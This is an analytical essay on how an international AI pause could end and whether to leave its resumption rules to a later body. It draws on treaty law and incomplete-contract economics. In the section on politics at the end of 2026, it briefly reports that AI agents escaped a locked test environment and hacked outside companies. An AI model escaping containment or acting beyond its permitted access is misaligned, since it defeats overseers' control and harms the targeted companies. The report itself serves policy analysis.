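# Leaving the resumption rules of an AI pause to a body created later

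## How an AI pause could end, and who could decide

An AI pause is a halt to, or a cap on, the development of more capable artificial intelligence. States could create one through a pause agreement, a treaty in which they promise to stop such development or keep it below a set level, for a fixed time or indefinitely. Supporters want to use the time to research how to make AI systems safe, strengthen security and hold public debate. Under most published proposals, development would resume at some point, because a permanent ban would also give up the benefits of the technology. A pause agreement therefore needs resumption rules, which set out the conditions under which the parties ease or end the pause and the procedure for deciding whether those conditions are met.

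Writers on AI pauses have focused mainly on the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that how a pause would end has received little attention, although states would want to know this before they signed. The terms for ending a pause are hard to set in advance, partly because nobody can yet say precisely what would make it safe to resume. One option is to begin the pause anyway and leave the resumption rules to a later body, meaning an organisation, council or conference that writes or applies them once the pause is under way. Whether this is wise depends largely on whether interested groups would take control of the body, whether it could reach decisions, and whether states can bind themselves to terms they have not seen.

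### What a compute limit restricts

Most treaty proposals rely on a compute limit, which caps the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP). Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, so the count gives a rough early indication of which models might be dangerous. Outsiders can also check the count, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips whose supply chain depends on a few companies.

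*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes treaty proposals in which controls begin anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The draft would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

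Because the limit is a number, the parties can ease a pause gradually. They might raise the limit on computation tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, then watch what the new models can do before deciding on another increase. Finke calls a condition for such an increase a relaxation condition, and a condition that permanently ends the agreement a termination condition. Raising the limit far enough amounts to termination. Small increases make each decision less consequential, but the parties can't fully reverse an increase by lowering the limit again, because the models trained in the meantime will still exist.

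A fixed compute limit also restricts developers less every year, because better algorithms and data let them get more capability out of the same computation, so many proposals provide for regular revision. One that Scholefield and colleagues describe has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute thresholds, suggest revising the limit every couple of months. Somebody must therefore have the power to change the limit from the first day of the pause, if only to lower it, and the question of who may raise it arises then too.

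### Five ways to end a pause

The parties can write criteria for ending the pause into the treaty, such as a requirement that researchers first solve a list of safety problems. Such criteria have few precedents. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015 and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

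A fixed end date is simpler because it leaves nothing to argue about, but it isn't tied to whether the danger has passed. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had a term of 15 years and could be extended by five. Finke notes that developers who expect a pause treaty to lapse can spend the pause preparing for a burst of work afterwards. Lobbyists can also time their campaigns to the deadline.

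A withdrawal clause lets one state leave on its own, usually after some months' notice. Many arms-control treaties allow this only when "extraordinary events" have jeopardised the state's "supreme interests". The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A treaty with many members can legally remain in force after one leaves, but a compute limit would probably not last if the United States or China left, since each would be holding back mainly on condition that the other did.

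The parties can also end the pause at any time by unanimous consent, or they can leave the resumption rules to a later body. Finke proposes a new organisation with five years to write them, while MIRI's draft and Plan A, a slowdown deal favoured at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rely on standing councils.

These methods differ most in their default outcome. If the later body or the parties decide nothing, the pause may lapse, continue or change automatically. A state that likes the default outcome only needs to prevent a decision.

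| Way of ending | Who decides | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written in advance | Whoever certifies that the criteria hold | The pause continues |
| Fixed end date | Nobody, once the treaty is in force | The pause lapses |
| Withdrawal | Each state for itself | The pause continues |
| Consent of all parties | Every party, each with a veto | The pause continues |
| Rules written by a later body | The body, with or without the parties' approval | Whatever the treaty lays down |

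### The default under treaty law

If a treaty does not say how it can end, general treaty law applies. The main text is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which the United States has never ratified but accepts in large part as customary law. Under Article 42, a state may leave a treaty only in a way that the treaty or the convention provides. The two ordinary ways, set out in Article 54, are to follow the treaty's own provisions or to get the consent of all the parties, which they can give at any time.

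Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if it can show that the parties intended to permit withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It must also give at least twelve months' notice. That is longer than the lead of American AI models over Chinese ones, which Finke puts at about seven months.

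Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. For an AI treaty, Finke thinks the likely case is a state outside the agreement that gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the negotiators of a pause would surely discuss that danger, and could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it. The International Court of Justice has read the article narrowly. When Hungary tried to escape a 1977 treaty on dams in the Danube, it cited the progress of environmental knowledge, among other things, and the court held that such developments were not completely unforeseen. A state that cited progress in AI safety research would get the same answer, because the purpose of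 the pause is to allow time for that progress.

A pause agreement of unlimited duration with no resumption rules would thus normally continue until every party agreed to end it, so any one of them could keep it in place. Amending the treaty would not easily solve this, because under Article 40 an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it unless the treaty provides otherwise. If half the parties accepted a later body's new rules, the other half would remain under the old limit. States that want those rules to bind everyone would have to say so in the original treaty. A great power could still break the agreement, and Finke assumes that it would suffer little beyond damage to its reputation.

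### Why criteria are hard to write

Good criteria, written in advance, would spare the parties most of these problems. A good criterion has to track the real danger, and all the parties have to be able to check whether it is met. Finke points out that these two aims usually conflict. For example, it is fairly easy to check that there have been no AI-related accidents or attacks, but a lack of incidents while the limit is in force is poor evidence of what would happen without it. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause incidents on purpose, while AI companies would have an incentive to satisfy the wording of the criterion regardless of its purpose.

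Testing the models themselves does not yet solve the problem. Small changes in the wording of a test question can alter a model's results considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, as saying that the tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Finke illustrates the risk of relying on such tests with an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025). Testers with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its criterion for raising the limit, it would have raised the limit too soon.

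Resumption also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Some researchers look for tests that would convince governments a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty on compute limits, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety instead. Once a pause is in force, the burden shifts to whoever wants to resume, and the limit stays if there is no accepted evidence of safety. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) openly accepts this and wants nobody ever to train powerful systems if researchers never learn how to make them safe.

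The best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, leaves open how to prove that its conditions for ending the ban have been met. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the statement and released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

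The statement contains no measure of scientific consensus or public buy-in and names nobody to certify that either condition has been met. Scientific consensus could mean a vote of national academies, a survey of AI researchers or the report of an international panel, and each would need a threshold. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. No scientific finding can determine how far that share would have to fall for there to be a consensus. Public buy-in would also need a threshold, and someone would have to decide which countries' publics count. Opinion data on limiting AI exist for the United States and Britain, but Finke found them sparse in most other countries.

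*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts an exchange in which Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected to this part of the statement. Ball could have accepted a call never to build superintelligence, but "until proven safe" worried him because he did not see how research could proceed under such a rule. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour law is far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison works for a campaign, which has to gather support before it drafts anything, but it works less well for a treaty. Legislatures that could define a child and bind everyone under them already existed, whereas states have no legislature above them, so they must either agree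 on the definition beforehand or create a body to supply it.

### Where politics stood at the end of 2026

No pause agreement exists. Calls to slow down multiplied during 2026, but most of them stop short of a pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the following day, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as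 The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Its request also does not cover the terms on which a slowdown would end.

In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a common pacing framework. They wanted cooperation to last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, but this condition also lacks a measure. At the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

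Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposal from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation instead. The closest it comes to a pause is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. The period would end on a fixed date, without anyone having to show that it was safe to proceed. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a further provision that would let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. The agency would need a reason to extend it, which again raises the question of what criteria should apply.

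The first responses, in early December, dealt mostly with how short a delay the plan would cause. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because companies would continue their research with the best model already in use. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, holding dangerous systems back until developers know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. Someone would again have to decide how high that confidence must be and whose confidence counts.

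### Writing rules, applying them and giving advice

The bodies in pause proposals are called agencies, councils or panels, but these names reveal little about their power. A body that writes the resumption rules decides what counts as safe enough, while one that only applies them judges whether a given model, or the state of research at a given time, meets a standard somebody else set. An advisory body reports its findings and leaves the decision to governments.

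In practice, the vaguer a treaty's standard is, the more of it the body applying it has to write. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve large training runs, and would allow systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety can be guaranteed. Formally, the agency would be applying a rule, but there is no accepted way of guaranteeing safety, so its staff would have to devise one and in doing so would write the rule. The same holds for the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, under which a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were "unacceptable".

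Expert advisers can also gain power over the decision. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which 33 countries contributed, informs governments but does not bind them. Finke considers a council of experts that would have to approve any increase in the limit. Such a council would hold a veto even if its members saw themselves as advisers. Its discretion would depend largely on the question the parties asked it. If asked for the overall likelihood of catastrophe, the experts would have to weigh mass unemployment against AI systems out of human control, and they might be more or less cautious than the governments that appointed them. Finke expects states to see this as a loss of sovereignty and to hesitate before signing. A narrower question, such as whether researchers have solved a listed technical problem, would limit the council to applying rules, but the parties would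 then have to write the list themselves.

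## Why parties leave terms unwritten, and what that costs them

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation that may arise. A pause agreement without resumption rules is incomplete in this sense, as are most business contracts and the founding laws of many public agencies. American utility commissions, for example, must set "just and reasonable rates" for electricity and telephone service, but their mandates omit most of the circumstances that could affect a fair price. Tirole (1999) gives this example in *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the theory, and lists the usual explanations for such gaps. The parties may be unable to foresee what will happen, or they may foresee too many possibilities to write down. Sometimes a court could not check afterwards which possibility had occurred.

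All of these difficulties affect resumption rules. Nobody can describe the right safety test for an AI system that researchers have not yet designed, and a state cannot easily verify what a rival reports about its own models. Economists developed the theory to explain why companies sometimes buy their suppliers instead of contracting with them. It also applies to a pause, because it deals with who gains from gaps in an agreement and how parties behave when they expect this.

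### The right to decide what the contract leaves open

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual control rights, which cover everything the contract leaves open. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract does not mention a second printing, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding these residual rights.

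In Grossman and Hart's model, two firms sign a contract, and their managers then make investments that pay off mainly within the partnership. Later, once circumstances are clear, the firms can negotiate over the production decisions they could not have described in the contract. Grossman and Hart assume that this negotiation costs nothing and that both sides know the same facts, so the firms always reach an efficient decision, whoever holds the residual right to make it. The right does affect how they divide the profit. A printer who owns the press, for example, can refuse a second printing, and so gets more of the money from it. The loss arises because a manager who expects a small share will invest too little from the start.

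The owner can't solve this by promising to use the residual right only when it helps both sides. That promise would be enforceable only if the parties specified those occasions in advance, and they left the right open because they couldn't.

A later body that writes the resumption rules would hold a residual control right over the compute limit. The case for such a body depends on Grossman and Hart's assumption that decisions nobody can describe today will become describable in time. This is plausible for a decision about a book's second printing. For AI safety, it means predicting that research during the pause will produce a standard states can write down. If the research doesn't produce one, the later body will face the same problem as the treaty's negotiators.

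### Hold-up

A party that has made an investment may have to bargain for its return with people who can now refuse to cooperate. Economists call this hold-up. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates it with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a yacht. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give the chef only 80, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon, gets 120 and makes the investment.

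States in a pause would make investments of this kind by opening data centres to inspectors, registering their chips and letting research teams disperse. If ten states each held a veto over resumption and divided the gains equally, each could expect a tenth of the gain from its own contribution, or 24 out of 240. The effect would be weaker for safety research, which has value outside the agreement, and a great power would probably get more than an equal share. But each additional veto reduces what the other members can expect from cooperating.

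Hart and Moore conclude that it can be efficient to give control to someone who is indispensable, even if that person has no important investment to make. In the example, everyone needs the tycoon's consent anyway, so his ownership adds no new obstacle. By the same reasoning, formal vetoes for the United States and China would do little harm to a pause agreement, because either could probably end the pause by leaving. Giving a veto to a state whose participation is not essential would create a new hold-up problem. Smaller states might still refuse to join on such unequal terms.

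### How much to leave open

In *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, Hart and Moore (2004) examine contracts in which the parties settle some terms and agree to negotiate the rest. They treat a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties promise to consider only the outcomes on the list, but they can bargain freely over those. A contract is tight if its list is short and loose if its list is long.

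In their numerical example, a buyer needs an input worth 20. The seller's cost will be either 10 or 16, with equal probability, and the buyer must invest before either side knows which. A tight contract fixes the price at 10. The seller refuses to deliver when the cost is 16, so they trade only half the time and the buyer gains 5 on average. A loose contract allows any price from 10 to 16. They always trade, and the total gain averages 7 instead of 5, but the seller bargains the price up to 15 when the cost is 10, so the buyer's average gain falls to 4.5. The loose contract is better if the buyer's investment costs no more than 4.5. If it costs between 4.5 and 5, the buyer will invest only under the tight contract.

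A pause agreement would be tight if it fixed a compute limit permanently, and very loose if it left everything to a later body. The relevant investment is whatever a state gives up before it knows the resumption rules. A state that has to give up more needs to know more about those rules in advance.

Hart and Moore also find that the parties should leave a term open only where they are uncertain about it. If they already know the range the answer should fall in, they should write that range into the contract. The parties to a pause might agree, for instance, that no single decision may raise the limit more than tenfold and that no increase may come in the first two years, and leave the rest to the later body. A state would then know the worst that could happen by a given date before seeing the rules.

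### Control that shifts with events

A contract can specify who will decide instead of what to do in each situation. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, study an entrepreneur without money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also values other things about the project. When the contract can't align their objectives, it may help to make control depend on events, so that the entrepreneur stays in charge while the business does well and the investor takes over if it does badly. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that Aghion and Bolton's main result about such arrangements needs a condition they did not state.

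A pause agreement could use the same method. A technical council might decide on small increases in the limit, and heads of government might take over the decisions after a serious accident. The parties would only have to agree on who would choose the response to the accident, not on the response itself. They would still need a trigger for this transfer that all of them could verify and none could manipulate, and writing one would be hard for the same reasons as writing a resumption criterion.

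### Formal authority, real authority and capture

The person with the right to decide does not always control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and control over the decision real authority. In their model, a principal has formal authority over which project to carry out, and an agent investigates the options and proposes one. The principal chooses the project it likes best if it is informed about the options, and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal, because it might choose something worse on its own.

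The principal becomes informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise its own probability by making more effort. The agent's preferred project goes ahead on the agent's authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If the principal is informed 20 per cent of the time and the agent 90 per cent, the agent has real authority in 72 per cent of cases. How much this costs the principal depends on how far their interests agree. Let B be the principal's benefit from its own favourite project and αB its average benefit from the agent's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, the principal can expect:

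EB + (1 − E)eαB

With the same probabilities and α = 0.5, this comes to 0.56B. If α were 0.9, it would be about 0.85B.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows that a body can come to serve an outside interest even when its members act honestly and reasonably, so capture does not require the lobbying, bribes or promised jobs usually blamed for it. The companies that build AI systems know most about them. If members of a later body could not examine an AI system themselves, they would often do best to follow the company's advice, and the company would recommend what suited it. If the pause continued by default, the body could protect itself somewhat by refusing any proposal it expected to be worse than keeping the current limit, but it would still have little means of telling which of the remaining proposals was best.

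An agent can gain real authority when its principal has too many decisions to make or too little time for each. The same can happen when several superiors share oversight, especially if they must agree unanimously before intervening. An international council of ministers that met a few times a year would have most of these weaknesses, so its own secretariat could gain real authority in the same way as the companies.

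The obvious remedy is to give the later body its own researchers, computers and access to models. However, Aghion and Tirole find that a better-informed principal overrules its agent more often, which gives the agent less reason to investigate. An agent may also withhold information it expects the principal to use against it. Companies might therefore do less safety research, or report less of it, under a well-informed regulator. The regulator would need enough capacity to make up for this, or a legal power to demand the companies' results.

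Capture can also prolong a pause. Tirole asks why governments reward inventors with patents instead of having a judge set a prize once the invention has proved its worth. One answer is that people would not trust the judge, who might be incompetent or have little reason to become informed, or might collude with the inventor to overstate the invention's value or with the government to understate it. A later body could likewise help companies resume too soon, or help a government prolong the pause to keep a rival from catching up.

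### Could the parties write the terms after all?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenged the theory's foundations. The theory's models assume that the parties cannot describe future events but can calculate what each arrangement will be worth to them. Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who can forecast their gains and losses could write the contract in those terms and fill in the physical details later, provided the contract included a procedure that gave each side a reason to report the details truthfully.

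Tirole's survey describes a simple case in which a research unit hopes to invent something for a user, but neither can say in advance what the invention will be. Under their contract, the unit will describe a technique, and the user will either accept it at a fixed price or refuse it and pay nothing. The contract forbids later negotiation. If a useful invention is worth 100 to the user and the price is 70, the user will buy it, but will refuse a worthless one. The unit can therefore count on being paid for a useful invention even though the contract doesn't describe it.

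The ban on later negotiation is essential. Without it, the user could refuse a useful invention and then offer to bargain. If the two split the value equally, the user would pay 50, and a researcher who foresaw this would not rely on the promised 70. Maskin and Tirole show that missing descriptions need not matter if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, under conditions that most models in the literature satisfy. Even if the parties can't commit, the result still holds in many of these models when they are risk-averse.

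Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory rigorous foundations. In it, contracts perform poorly when the environment is complex, outsiders cannot verify what has happened, and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, objected that this result depends on a hidden assumption that one party can extract money by threatening to do something that would hurt both. Without it, a contract that gives the buyer an option to purchase works well even in very complex environments. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, disputes only the literature's foundations and accepts that it has taught economists a good deal about ownership.

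A pause agreement that followed Maskin and Tirole's approach would set an acceptable level of risk and a division of benefits, and leave the technical tests for later. But states would have to put probabilities on outcomes about which experts disagree widely. They also could not rule out renegotiation, because treaty law lets the parties change or end a treaty whenever they all consent. And a state can threaten to do something that would hurt everyone, such as resuming the race. A pause is therefore more like the cases in which contracts perform poorly than the cases in which missing descriptions do no harm.

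### What remains without a court

Most of these results assume that someone will enforce at least part of the agreement. Two companies can usually rely on a court to protect ownership of a printing press, even if the court can't judge how hard each side worked. Two states can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both accept its jurisdiction, and no police force carries out its judgments.

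| Theory | What someone must enforce | What remains between states |
|---|---|---|
| Residual rights and hold-up (Grossman and Hart; Hart and Moore, 1990) | Ownership of the assets | Each state's physical control of the data centres on its territory |
| Open terms within a list (Hart and Moore, 2004) | The promise not to go outside the list | Terms that every side still prefers to no agreement |
| Control that shifts with events (Aghion and Bolton) | The transfer of control | A transfer that the side losing control accepts |
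| Formal and real authority (Aghion and Tirole) | The right to overrule | Influence based on information |
| Contracts written in gains and losses (Maskin and Tirole) | The whole contract, without renegotiation | Very little |

Hart and Moore's 1990 paper defines the owner's right as the ability to exclude others from an asset. By this standard, a later body would control little. It might have the legal right to set the compute limit, but it could not exclude a government from chips in that government's own territory. Capture through information does not depend on court enforcement, so it would remain a danger even if the body's formal powers proved weak.

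Private parties also manage without courts much of the time. According to the review article *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, they often write simple contracts on purpose and expect to renegotiate once they know more. They rely on reputation, repeated dealings and norms of reciprocity to discourage cheating. States can do the same, but these methods work only while each side expects to need the other's cooperation in future. A government that believed advanced AI would give it a permanent advantage might care little about its reputation.

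### How states handle uncertain agreements

States often deal with uncertainty by limiting how long they are bound. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. The typical agreement has a finite duration and a withdrawal clause and does not create an intergovernmental body. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones end on a set date. Koremenos notes that this conflicts with the common belief that states make their promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

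She argues that a government may refuse to sign at all if it fears that circumstances will turn the agreement against it, and that an end date insures it against this risk. An earlier test in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use finite durations more when they are more uncertain and more risk-averse, and less when such provisions are more burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* offers another explanation, that the legal and institutional setting of the negotiations strongly influences how long an agreement will last.

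Renegotiation helps only if the parties learn something useful in the meantime. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide its gains and find out through experience. The more uncertain they are, the more they want to limit the agreement's duration and renegotiate it. Random variation in outcomes makes renegotiation less useful, because it hides the agreement's effect on each side. In an AI pause, governments might find it hard to tell whether a rival had gained from the pause, from secret work or from an unrelated discovery.

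Vagueness may also help an agreement survive. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that either side can leave at any time and that favours one of them, though neither knows which at the start. Each side joins if it is optimistic enough and leaves once it is convinced that the agreement favours the other. Vaguer terms slow this learning and prolong the agreement, while precedents can end it. By this logic, states might stay in a pause without resumption rules because each could still hope for rules it liked. The later body's first important decision would remove some of that hope and could prompt the disappointed side to leave.

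States sometimes leave even questions of sovereignty unsettled. In *Contracting States*, Cooley and Spruyt apply the idea of incomplete contracts to agreements between states to share or transfer territory and government functions. These agreements are often deliberately ambiguous and open to later renegotiation. Some have remained stable and others have collapsed, so missing terms alone do not determine whether an agreement fails.

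States also commonly delegate decisions to outside bodies. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found some form of delegation in almost half of international agreements. States most often delegate the settlement of disputes, which normally means applying rules the parties have already written. They delegate to outside bodies more when there are many parties with differing interests and when uncertainty or enforcement is a serious problem, as both would be in a pause. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, add that the extent of a delegation depends on the legal effect of the body's decisions and on its independence from the states. If a later body's rules bound every member and its staff took no instructions from governments, the delegation would be among the most extensive by both measures.

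Postponing the resumption rules makes it easier to begin a pause but still leaves the parties in conflict over them. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that when parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because a cheater would lose many years of benefits. It is also harder to reach, because each side will live with the terms for years and so has more reason to hold out for better ones. If the later body had to write permanent resumption rules, its members would have strong reasons to hold out. Rules that expired after a few years would give them less to fight over but would require repeated negotiations.

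### How the default outcome shapes the bargain

The default outcome affects the result even when the parties agree. Suppose the strictness of the resumption rules runs from 0 (resume now) to 1 (never resume). State A wants 0.3 and state B wants 0.8. Each state's loss is the distance between the result and its ideal, and both must agree to any rule.

If the pause lapses by default, failure to agree produces 0. A then loses 0.3, so it will accept any rule up to 0.6, which is as far above its ideal as 0 is below it. B loses 0.8 and would accept any rule at all. A rule is efficient if neither state can do better without the other doing worse, which is true here of any rule between the two ideals. The efficient rules that both will accept therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

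If the pause continues by default, the outcome of failing to agree is 1. B then loses only 0.2 from failure and refuses any rule below 0.6, while A loses 0.7 and would accept any rule. The efficient deals lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The strictest rule B could obtain if the pause lapsed by default, 0.6, is therefore the most lenient rule A could obtain if it continued by default.

| Default outcome | A accepts | B accepts | Efficient deals | Deal with equal gains |
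|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the pause lapses) | 0 to 0.6 | Any rule | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 (a moderate rule applies) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 only | None; the default stays |
| 1 (the pause continues) | Any rule | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last column shows the efficient deal that improves on the default by the same amount for each state. When the default is a lapse, that deal is 0.3, which gives A exactly what it wants and leaves each state 0.3 better off. When the default is continuation, the deal is 0.8, which gives B exactly what it wants and leaves each state 0.2 better off. The states' wishes and bargaining skill are the same in both cases. The outcome differs because the default favours the state that has less to lose if they fail to agree.

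Any default between 0.3 and 0.8, including a moderate one of 0.5 that seems fair, leaves the two states nothing to negotiate, because any change would make one of them worse off. Choosing such a default therefore amounts to writing the resumption rule in advance.

The talks deadlock if they also include a state C whose ideal rule is the default. If the pause lapses by default, C wants 0 and loses nothing when talks fail. Any rule above 0 would make C worse off, so C vetoes it. A and B would both be better off with a rule of 0.3, but they can't pass it or any other rule. If the pause continues by default and C wants 1, C blocks every rule below 1 for the same reason. C's preference for the default and its veto are enough to cause the deadlock, even if every party negotiates competently, in good faith and with good information.

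A and B could still try to buy C's consent. Compared with the lapse, a rule of 0.3 leaves A and B each 0.3 better off and C 0.3 worse off, so a payment to C worth between 0.3 and 0.6 would leave none of them worse off. This assumes that something such as money or access to AI services can compensate C, which may not be true if C believes its survival is at stake. They could also let two states out of three decide, which would restore the range from 0.3 to 0.6. But C might then leave, and if the pause could not survive without C, changing the voting rule would achieve nothing.

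### Promises about a decision still to come

A state that joins a pause before the resumption rules exist has to forecast them, and its forecast may be wrong because the other members change. Suppose the pause lapses by default, and B joins expecting a rule between 0.3 and 0.6. Before the decision, A's companies gain a lead and A's ideal rule falls to 0.1, so A will now accept nothing above 0.2. By then B has kept its side of the agreement, perhaps giving up a great deal to do so, and will get 0.2 at most.

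Elections can cause similar shifts. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Political Science Now, 2018) summarises an American Political Science Review article that treats any agreement made before an election as the basis for bargaining afterwards. A change in domestic politics, including in the positions of the parties, can then alter how large a concession a government can extract. A pause of several years would almost certainly span elections in some member states, so the government that made the forecast might not be the one that had to accept the result.

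If the pause continues by default, the treaty gives B more protection, but only if A stays. Suppose that A's ideal is again 0.3 and that its departure would end the pause. If A leaves, the outcome is 0 and A loses 0.3, plus any penalty for leaving, such as sanctions or damage to its reputation. Under a permanent pause it would lose 0.7, so it will leave rather than accept one unless the penalty is at least 0.4. Under a rule of 0.8 it would lose 0.5, so the penalty must be at least 0.2 to keep it in. If there is no penalty, A will accept no rule above 0.6, the same as if the treaty had said that the pause would lapse.

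Other states will find A's promise to stay credible only if A would lose more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. If A's ideal falls to 0.1 as its companies pull ahead, the penalty for leaving must be at least 0.6 to hold A to the rule of 0.8, three times as much as before. Penalties that the parties thought sufficient when they signed may fail when one of them gains a lead, which is when the others most need protection.

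### Exit rights, vetoes, hostages and small steps

A right of withdrawal protects a state from resumption rules it cannot accept, and some states would not join without one. It also gives every essential member a threat to use in negotiations. A waiting period before withdrawal takes effect can limit that threat. The announcement of a talk by Koremenos at UC Santa Barbara (2017) describes how such provisions constrain a state, and suggests that those in the Paris Agreement could preserve cooperation through one American president's time in office. The United States did leave in November 2020, on the earliest date the agreement allowed, but its government had said in 2017 that it would immediately stop carrying it out. A notice period delays the legal exit more reliably than the change in policy. For a pause, the change in policy would be the greater danger, because a state could begin preparing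 a large training run on the day it gave notice.

A veto lets a state protect its interests without leaving the agreement, and the great powers would probably insist on one before joining. Vetoes can cause deadlock, and their effect also depends on whether unanimity is needed to approve a decision or to block it. If every member must approve an increase in the limit, one state that is satisfied with the current limit can prevent it. If the secretariat's decisions take effect unless all members object, one state can stop the others from overruling the secretariat. Aghion and Tirole's finding about unanimous intervention applies here, since a rule that seems to give each government more control can reduce the control they have collectively.

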